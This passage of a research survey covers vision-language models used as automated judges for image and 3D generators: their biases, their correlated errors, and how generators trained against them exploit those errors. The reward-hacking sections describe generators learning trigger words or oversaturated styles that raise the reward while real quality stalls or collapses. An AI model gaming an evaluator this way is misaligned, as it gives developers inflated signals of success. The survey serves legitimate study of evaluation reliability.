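| Pair | Two judges agree | Geometry score agrees with judge | CLIP similarity agrees with judge |
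|---|---|---|---|
| Intact meshes from the two generators | 95% | 91% | 37% |
| TripoSR mesh and its damaged copy | 97% | 80% | 70% |
| Stable Fast 3D mesh and its damaged copy | 82% | 40% | 38% |
| Different generators, at least one mesh damaged | 72% | 53% | 46% |
| All pairs | 83% | 62% | 48% |

On the 98 pairs set aside for testing, the geometry score agreed with the judge only 52% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and the researchers had set a target of at least 75%. The score did well only where the faults were easy to see. The researchers also trained a formula to combine the measures, but it gave almost all the weight to one property of the mesh and ranked the pairs exactly as the geometry score did.

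No people checked these verdicts, so the kappa of 0.66 measures only agreement between two models. Two judges that both simply preferred the shinier mesh would agree every time, however often they were wrong. If two judges were instead equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, each being right with probability p, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and an agreement of 83% would mean that each was right 91% of the time.

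The damaged copies provide a partial test, because the intact mesh ought to win. With Stable Fast 3D, the reference judge chose the intact mesh only 40% of the time, although the two judges agreed on 82% of these pairs. Asaria and colleagues point out that this generator makes open shells, on which missing faces are barely visible at the resolution they used. The judges were therefore probably agreeing about something other than the damage. There were only 50 of these pairs, and both judges assessed only some of them.

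### Preference for a model's own outputs

A language model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, and when it acts as a judge, it tends to score such text higher. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens in models that take images. Twelve VLMs each captioned 4,500 photographs, and every model then scored every caption.

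A judge may score its own captions highly because they are good, not because it is biased. To separate the two, Koyama and colleagues adjusted for how generous each judge was and compared its score for its own captions with the other judges' scores for the same captions. All 12 models scored their own captions above the group average. When the judges also saw human-written captions, the excess ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3. These figures show how far a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds to its own score.

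Gemini 2.5 Pro once described a stack of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It then gave its own caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their usual level. Related models also favoured one another. For example, LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two successors that had inherited parts of its training.

Combining five models into a panel reduced the bias. GPT-4o's excess for its own captions was 1.08 without reference captions, and the panel's excess for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one collection of captions and slightly less well on another.

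Captions are text, so this doesn't show that a judge favours images or objects from its own developer. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found no such favouritism when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini judged edited photographs. Gemini accepted 99.4% of real photographs but only 43.8% of edited ones, the lowest share among the three judges. That study also had no human ratings. Even for text, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

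### Expectations from the text

The language model inside a VLM has learned how things usually are, and this knowledge can override what the picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests for this with images of 91 familiar animals with one extra leg each. A model that relies on its knowledge of dogs instead of counting should answer that a five-legged dog has four legs. *CounterCount* (2026) notes that VLMs can miscount even when they attend to the relevant objects.

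A specification also creates expectations, because it names what should be in the scene. The judge that reported a flashlight and a laptop in a scene with neither had just read a description that mentioned both.

Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, measured how much judges rely on text by taking the picture away. Seven VLMs from different companies chose the better of two written answers to a question about an image:

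| What the judge saw besides the text | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The right image | 77.6% |
| An unrelated image | 74.9% |
| No image | 66.0% |

Replacing the right image with an unrelated one reduced judges' performance by only 2.7 points. Shu also found that 61.5% of the errors judges made with the image were on questions that the same judge got wrong without it. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the overlap would be about a third, which is the judges' error rate without the image. In another 22.5% of errors, the judge correctly answered a separate question about the disputed detail but still chose the wrong answer. Only 3.0% clearly involved misreading the detail. These judges were comparing written answers, and the effect may be smaller when the items being compared are images.

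*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges also prefer written answers that sound more informative, even when the image doesn't support them. Swapping the order of the answers or matching their length doesn't remove this preference.

One correction is to have the judge write down what it sees before it considers the claims it has to check. In *MJ1*, this kind of prompt raised accuracy on edited images by 3.8 points. Another is to hide the expected answer, by asking how many drawers a dresser has instead of whether it has exactly six. A yes to the second question is weak evidence. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B about several possible counts for each image, 97.1% of its yes-or-no answers were right, but it accepted the correct count and no other for only 90.4% of all images and 63.3% of those showing dressers.

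### Generous and bunched scores

Many judges give higher scores than people do and use only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes this to judging items in isolation, where most answers look good. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) found the same pattern for charts on a five-point scale:

| Rater | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 3.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.89 |
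| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.53 |
| GPT-5 | 3.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.02 |
| Model fine-tuned on experts' scores | 3.11 |

Several of the models gave most charts a score close to 4. Clustered scores produce ties and let small random errors determine which item ranks higher. Some judges also avoid both ends of the scale, although *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence for this comes almost entirely from text.

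Fine-tuning on human scores corrected both problems for charts. For text, *You're Hired* (2026) tried comparing items side by side after a judge had given ten candidates either 9 or 9.5 out of 10. The new instructions were to look for concrete differences and avoid equal scores. This spreads the scores out but may also lead the judge to invent differences between items of equal quality.

A judge that is equally lenient toward every system still ranks them correctly. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), two judges scored four systems that translate the text in images. They gave every system a higher score than people did, by about 1.8 points on average, but ranked the systems in the same order. With a fixed pass mark, the judges would have passed too many translations.

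Judges are often more lenient with some generators than with others. People rejected most of the traffic-light images that the generator FLUX.2-dev made for Li and colleagues, for reasons such as several sets of lights on one pole. The judges had the same written rules but often gave a plausible count and passed the image, which raised FLUX's score on this task by more than 70 points in several set-ups. Over all seven tasks, people put the generator Qwen-Image 25.4 points ahead of FLUX. All 20 combinations of judge model and instructions tested shrank this lead, by 7.5 to 25.0 points.

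People put a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points ahead of FLUX, but Qwen3.5-4B put it 3.1 to 6.4 points behind under all four sets of instructions. The traffic lights strongly influenced this result, and the rules for them were hard to apply. When two of the researchers labelled the same images, they disagreed on whether to reject about 14% of them.

Allowing the judge to reject an image as unsuitable for counting helped in some cases. With a few examples in the prompt, this option raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with people from a kappa of 0.66 to 0.76, but the judge still shrank Qwen-Image's lead by 9.1 points.

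### Polish, colour and detail

A judge that reduces many criteria to one score may rely on features that are easy to see and usually accompany quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of high-contrast artefacts, which can earn a high score without improving the image.

In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's ratings of generated images agreed fairly well with people's ratings on relevance to the prompt and beauty. But the VLM didn't penalize unreadable text, glitches along edges or misaligned layouts enough. An image that looks good overall can therefore score high despite flaws that people would notice.

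Asking about one criterion at a time should help only if the judge responds to the criterion. *VisionQ* reports that its trained judge relied more on the images than the original model did, yet changed fewer of its answers when the criterion changed. Relying more on the images can therefore strengthen a judge's general impression without making it judge a criterion such as shape separately. These results don't isolate the effect of colour or detail. A direct test of colour would change only an object's colour and check whether the verdict on its shape also changed.

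### Mistakes that different models share

A panel of judges can outvote a mistake that only one of them makes, but not one that most of them share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another, a task that involves only text. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

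All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Models that answer questions about images also tend to get the same questions wrong. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 vision-language models from eight families. Their results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families, and a different calculation found that the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. When each family voted internally and then cast one joint vote, the result was correct on 26% of the questions where the majority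 had outvoted a correct best model. But such questions made up only 2.5% of the main test, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easier questions.

Adding a model from a new family to a panel of judges usually helps more than adding a new prompt. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judging set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes because their errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.53 between set-ups from the same model family and 0.34 between set-ups from different families. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a three-model procedure for judging which values an image conveys had a kappa of 0.65 with people, but one model on its own did slightly better.

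The most direct evidence on generated images comes from Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*. For each of 398 prompts, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B picked the best of 16 images. People then decided whether the pick matched the prompt, and other judges assessed it too. For comparison, they all assessed one image per prompt from a further-trained version of the generator, which no VLM had picked. Bhatnagar ran the test twice with new draws of images:

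| Judge | Wrong picks that it passed | Other wrong images that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% and 41% | 19% and 7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32% and 36% | 18% and 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% and 36% | 15% and 8% |
| Object detector with rules | 14% and 17% | 9% and 7% |

The three VLMs were much more likely to pass a wrong image if another VLM had picked it, which suggests that their mistakes are related to the picker's. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions of the generator may make different kinds of mistakes. Still, neither a larger model nor one from another family avoided the problem. Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent either, since InternVL3.5-8B contains a Qwen language model.

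The detector passed far fewer wrong picks, but it also rejected 21% of the correct ones in the first test, mostly because of its colour check. Requiring an image to pass both Qwen3-VL-8B and the detector let through only 11% of the wrong picks but rejected 22% of the correct ones.

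## How judge errors change what is learned

A generator trained against a judge learns from the judge's mistaken passes as well as its correct ones. How much harm an error does depends on whether the generator can learn to trigger it again, and error rates don't show that.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Many set-ups then use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which measures each output against the group of outputs for the same specification:

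advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge passes two of eight kitchens. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passed kitchen has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

A score, such as a grade or the probability of "yes", can rank eight kitchens that all fail. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four kitchens score 0.93, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.95, the difference of 0.02 may be noise, yet their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the judge had failed two and passed two.

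The judge can estimate an agent's progress after each step, so that useful actions are rewarded before the task is complete. If the reward is the estimate itself, the agent can keep collecting it by standing still at a point that the judge rates as 80% complete. If the reward is the change in the estimate since the last step, standing still earns nothing. The rewards then add up to the final estimate minus the first, so any error in the final estimate carries over in full to the total reward.

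When the judge compares outputs in pairs, a developer can fit a reward model r to its verdicts with the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only differences in r, so no value of r marks an output as acceptable. A generator whose kitchens all lack a required kettle can still increase its reward by making them more attractive.

### The optimum under a penalty

In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model maximises

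average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The best possible solution is

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At this optimum, r(y) − β × ln(new/old) is the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, shifting some probability towards the first would improve the total.

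Direct preference optimisation solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × ln(new/old) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula lets a developer fit the generator directly to the comparisons.

Under this formula, two outputs with the same reward keep their relative odds, however small β becomes. If a false pass was five times as likely as a real success before training, it is still five times as likely afterward.

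### A judge that is 95% accurate

Suppose 1% of a generator's kitchens meet the specification, and the judge passes 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It judges 0.009 + 0.9405 of all kitchens correctly, or about 95%. It passes 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585 of them, so its precision, the share of passed kitchens that meet the specification, is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%.

Assume first that the errors are systematic, so that a given kitchen always gets the same verdict. The formula multiplies the probability of every passed kitchen by exp(1/β), whether it deserved to pass or not:

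| Penalty | Kitchens that pass | Kitchens that meet the specification | Judge's accuracy on these kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9% | 1.0% | 95% |
| β = 1 | 14.4% | 2.3% | 88% |
| β = 0.5 | 31.5% | 4.9% | 73% |
| β = 0.2 | 90.2% | 13.9% | 24% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 15.4% | 15% |

Training has helped, since 15% is much better than 1%. But a developer who watched only the reward would think the generator was nearly perfect. The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy has dropped from 95% to 15% because the generator no longer makes the kitchens that the judge correctly failed.

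The penalty doesn't favour real successes either. The nearest model that always passes has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.0585) = 2.8 from the starting model. A model that always passes and always succeeds is further away, at ln(1/0.009) = 4.7. Both earn the full reward, so the first scores higher after the penalty.

Picking a passed item from many samples has the same limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct item when a developer draws N samples and picks one at random from those that pass:

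success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the share of samples that are correct and pass, and s is the share that pass. The fraction a/s is the judge's precision. For the kitchens:

| Samples | At least one meets the specification | The picked kitchen meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% |

With 100 samples there is usually a good kitchen in the batch, but the judge can't tell the developer which one it is.

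### The same error rates, redrawn at random

If the judge has the same error rates but redraws its errors on every query, a good kitchen passes 90% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, whatever it looks like. The expected rewards are therefore 0.90 and 0.05, and no kind of bad kitchen has as high an expected reward as a good one. With these rewards, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.85/β). At β = 0.2, the generator succeeds 41% of the time, compared with 14% when the errors were systematic. At β = 0.1, it succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 15%.

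If the judge's errors are random, the pass rate can't rise above 90%, the rate for good kitchens, but if they are systematic, it approaches 100%. A reward above the judge's known true positive rate is therefore a sign that the trained model has learned something about the judge's errors, though possibly only how to avoid false negatives.

Even when the judge's errors are random, picking is still limited if the judge sees each sample only once, because only 15% of the samples that pass are good. Repeating the query would help with random errors but not with systematic ones. With random errors, a good kitchen passes three independent queries 72.9% of the time and a bad one 0.0125% of the time, so 98% of the kitchens that pass all three would be good.

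Real judges fall between these cases. Iyengar tested repeated judging on written answers, drawing each verdict from one of eight language models. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but barely changed the final success rate. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change increased the rejection of wrong answers and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

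Both versions of the kitchen example have the same confusion table, and so the same accuracy, precision and kappa, but one generator ends up at 15% and the other near 100%. A confusion table alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of training.

### Theory for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when errors are random. The important quantity is

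J = true positive rate − false positive rate

which is 0.85 for the kitchen judge. In the simplest version of their model, where an output is either good or bad, the share p of bad outputs changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, bad outputs die out. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J mostly changes the speed of learning and not its destination.

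The slowdown can be larger than expected from J. At the start of the kitchen example, false passes raise σ from 0.10 to 0.23. By this equation, the judge's errors cut learning speed to 36% of its value with a perfect judge.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt:

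| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction follows the sign of J, as predicted. The claim about the destination has weaker support because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one. The two rows with J = 0.3 also suggest that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* for agents that learn from a VLM's similarity scores.

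When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, even random judge errors lower the final success rate. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a balance point that depends on J. In the kitchen example with β = 0.2, a perfect judge would give 60% success and the noisy one gives 41%, however long training continues. The noise has the same effect as raising β from 0.2 to 0.235.

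In other experiments, the amount of random noise a model could tolerate varied widely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checks used as rewards for language models, nearly all on text or code. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Another study, which used a fixed training length and a penalty, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. So in practice, a positive J does not guarantee that training will work, even when the errors are random.

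### Errors that training can find

Systematic errors can lead to much worse results than the 15% in the kitchen example. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums with decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. They deliberately added errors to the checker. With a correct checker, the models improved from about 20% to 90%.

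When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one of the models stalled at 64%. It learned to open with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. When the accepted word was "python" instead, the same model ended below 1%, because it had learned to write Python-like code and make up a result instead of doing the sum.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger, computed with the correct checker. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage. It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers:

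| Trigger in the starting model's outputs | Usually goes with good answers | Usually goes with bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Performance stalls below the clean result | Performance collapses |
| Rare | The trigger can spread, and performance stalls | The trigger tends to die out, with little effect |

A judge that wrongly passes any kitchen in warm light would probably cause a stall, since a warmly lit kitchen can still have four chairs. A judge that passes any kitchen too dark to count the chairs could cause a collapse.

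The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by limiting it to one side of the correct answer. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

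False negatives did less damage. A checker that rejected every answer in English started with a false negative rate near 100%, but it only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and the other model inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. However, a checker that rejects every answer to one type of question gives the model nothing to learn from on questions of that type.

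### How real training departs from the formula

The 15% result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, can adjust each output separately, and explores everything the starting model could produce. It also considers only one specification, while a real training set has many. On specifications where the starting model never succeeds, every pass is false and the limit is zero.

In practice, the generator learns only from the outputs it samples. A group of eight kitchens has about a 7% chance of containing a real success that passes and about a 33% chance of containing a false pass. A neural network also learns general patterns rather than individual outputs, so one false pass makes similar kitchens more likely in the next round, where they can pass again.

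This feedback can make training succeed or fail almost completely. Rad and colleagues show that without a penalty, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever kind of correct output was most common at the start. If the judge's errors are systematic, the same mathematics should apply to whichever kind of output passes most often. In the kitchen example, real success would fall close to zero if that were a kind of bad kitchen, or rise close to 100% if it were a good kind.

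Chance and the starting model's habits affect which of a judge's errors training exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. In another experiment, five of ten runs with the same judge on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

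Some systematic errors stay harmless because the model can't learn to exploit them. In a study of incomplete unit tests, false passes inflated the training reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

### When outputs leave the tested range

The kitchen example also assumes that the judge's verdict on each kitchen is fixed and known. A developer measures error rates on the starting model's outputs, but training produces different ones. Iyengar found that fixed unit tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because better models' wrong programs are closer to being right. A false positive rate measured before training can therefore be far too low afterwards, although precision need not fall, since a better model also writes more correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report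 a similar shift during training on medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend.

Researchers first measured this kind of decline carefully with learned reward models for text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the large model's score:

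picking the best of n samples: score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the second where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Changing the penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve and didn't improve the score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

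Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout that data, but not beyond some greater length. Noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of every gain in the score would be a gain in quality, so quality would keep rising.

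*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference training, which has no separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further a developer can go with more data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

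√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Collecting more comparisons therefore helps very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Their experiments on text fitted this shape well (R² = 0.992), but ln M without the square root fitted almost as well (0.990). The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a model on the reward.

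These curves are for text, and their constants may not apply to images. But in Bhatnagar's experiment with images, when one VLM picked the best of 16, other VLM judges became much more likely to pass the wrong ones. Picking the best of 16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, and training can go much further.

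## Image and 3D generators trained against a judge

When Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a language model against a small reward model, the reward kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same problem in image generation. They trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

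- HPS, a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on people's choices between images
- an object detector, which gives a high score when it finds the objects that the prompt names
- a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

They tracked each run on its own reward and on several other automatic measures:

| Reward | What improved | What got worse | How the images looked |
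|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and an aesthetic score | Correct objects and match with the prompt | Oversaturated colours, striking backgrounds |
| Detector | The detector's score | HPS, aesthetic score, a measure of image quality | Simple scenes centred on the named objects |
| Fine-tuned VLM | The VLM's score | The same three measures | The same |
| HPS and detector | Both, more moderately | Less than in the other runs | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

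The HPS run went wrong first, with most measures collapsing shortly after step 1,200. Three measures that no run used as a reward, including VQAScore, did not improve consistently in any run. The gains were therefore mostly limited to each run's reward and to similar measures.

Distorted objects appeared in all four runs. Hong and colleagues show duplicated limbs, tennis rackets with impossible shapes, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They later built a score to detect such flaws, but it did not improve meaningfully during any run, so at best the rewards left the flaws in place.

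### Rewards that miss broken objects

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had marked one as free of visible flaws and the other as flawed. A good reward should score the flawless image higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half right:

| Reward | Flawless image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
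| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (a VLM trained to score images) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (added by Hong and colleagues) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did about as well as guessing. The detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where it gave different scores, but it gave the same score to both images in the other 143. When the scores tie, a distortion can spread if it accompanies something that raises the reward. The aesthetic score is misleading here, because it scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain.

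ArtifactReward is a prompt for having an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no". Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and improved it with a program that collected images the model had misjudged, used them to generate new wordings, kept the best and repeated the process. This took only about 200 labelled images. One of the resulting prompts lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

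They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. These are the realism scores on a benchmark called WISE, for versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | 1 billion | With ArtifactReward | 7 billion | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
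| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case. Aesthetic scores fell in the runs that used HPS, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

But GPT-4o gave all these scores, and two fine-tuned language models scored the study's other benchmark. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators' images. Without them, it is hard to tell why GPT-4o rated the small model as more realistic after every kind of training, including the runs that Hong and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The small model may have been so poor at first that training helped despite the distortions, or GPT-4o may miss many of the same distortions that the rewards miss. GPT-4o did detect some damage in the larger model, whose realism score fell after training on HPS or the detector alone.

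The measured benefit of ArtifactReward also depends on the judge. When it was added to HPS and the detector on the small model, GPT-4o's realism score rose by 0.096, but the other benchmark's score for perceived quality rose by only 0.001. ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are used to assess similar things, and Bhatnagar's experiment showed that VLMs tend to accept one another's mistakes. The results justify trying such a reward, but they don't show that people would find fewer broken objects. ArtifactReward also scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could make such flaws more common.

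### One judge, several ways of asking

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varies only how the same judge evaluates images. The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using Qwen3-VL-8B to grade each image separately, choose among all the images for a prompt at once, or compare them two at a time.

Showing a judge all the images at once makes its verdict on each one depend on the others. Chang and colleagues took groups of eight images and swapped one clearly inferior image for another. This changed the judge's favourite among the remaining seven in 17.6 percentage points more groups than swapping near-identical copies of one bad image did. Shuffling the order reversed the sign of at least one image's advantage in 89% of groups, so the order alone determined whether training would favour that image.

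Swap-Pair asks the judge to compare every pair of images in a group in both orders, then combines the judge's confidence from the two answers. An image's reward is its total score, with one point for each image it beats and half a point for each tie. A group of eight takes 56 questions, compared with one when the judge sees all the images together.

Chang and colleagues evaluated the trained generators by counting how often HPS scored the new image higher than the original model's image for the same prompt. With Swap-Pair, this share was 11.4 points higher than with all images shown at once, and 10.2 points higher than with separate grades. HPS was not part of these rewards, but Hong and colleagues found that it favours oversaturated images, so it is a weak check on its own. Chang and colleagues report that people also preferred the images from Swap-Pair, and that its lead grew when training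 ran three times as long, though the lead could have grown because the alternatives got worse.

### A 3D generator that barely changed

Training a generator on a judge's preferences can also fail to improve it. In *Judging to Improve*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) used the order-corrected comparisons from their earlier work to adapt TRELLIS, an open model that builds a 3D object from one photo, to make better furniture without human labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied the preferences for training, and InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, compared the adapted generator with the original on eight new objects.

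The judge needed changes before it was usable for training. When it received seven images at once, its verdict flipped every time their order changed, so each comparison was reduced to two images. A common way of rendering TRELLIS's output made broken surfaces look intact, so it was replaced with surface-normal images from four viewpoints, which made holes visible. The judge also had no reference photo, so it could prefer a clean but incorrect object.

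Even then, two outputs from TRELLIS for the same photo were usually too similar to rank. The judge's verdict depended on the order of the outputs in 15 of 16 pairs. Asaria and colleagues therefore paired a normal output with one deliberately made worse by using far too little computation. The judge preferred the normal output 89% of the time. But the generator probably learns little from such pairs, since they mostly train it to avoid faults that it doesn't normally produce.

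Fine-tuning on the judge's favourites and three versions of preference training all had a win rate of zero against the original model on clean photos. Neither side had many consistent wins, because the judge's verdicts mostly flipped when the order of the two objects was swapped. One version did get much worse, with a large drop in the share of valid geometry. In the others, the training loss could improve while the finished objects stayed almost the same.

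The best result came from photos the researchers had cropped, partly covered, shrunk and blurred. They trained a small add-on to reconstruct the image features of the undamaged photo, and its win rate rose with the severity of the damage, from 0.125 to 0.25 to 0.50. The add-on learned from pairs of damaged and clean photos, not from the judge's preferences, so even this result isn't evidence that the judge's verdicts improved the generator.

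Eight objects are also too few for a firm conclusion. A generator with a true win rate of 65%, the target Asaria and colleagues set, would still win four or fewer of eight comparisons about 29% of the time. The evaluating judge was unreliable at the middle level of damage, where it preferred the object made from the clean photo only half the time. No people compared the results, so the study shows neither a gain nor reward hacking.

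### Improving one object at a time

A judge can also guide the generation of a single object without changing the generator's weights. If the object scores well because of a mistake by the judge, only that object is affected, whereas training the weights can lead the generator to produce objects that exploit the same mistake repeatedly.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let Language Constrain Geometry*, did this by tracing the judge's answer back through the rendered images to the object's shape. Qwen2.5-VL-7B sees several views and answers whether the object matches the text and has sound geometry. The reward is

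log P("Yes") − log P("No")

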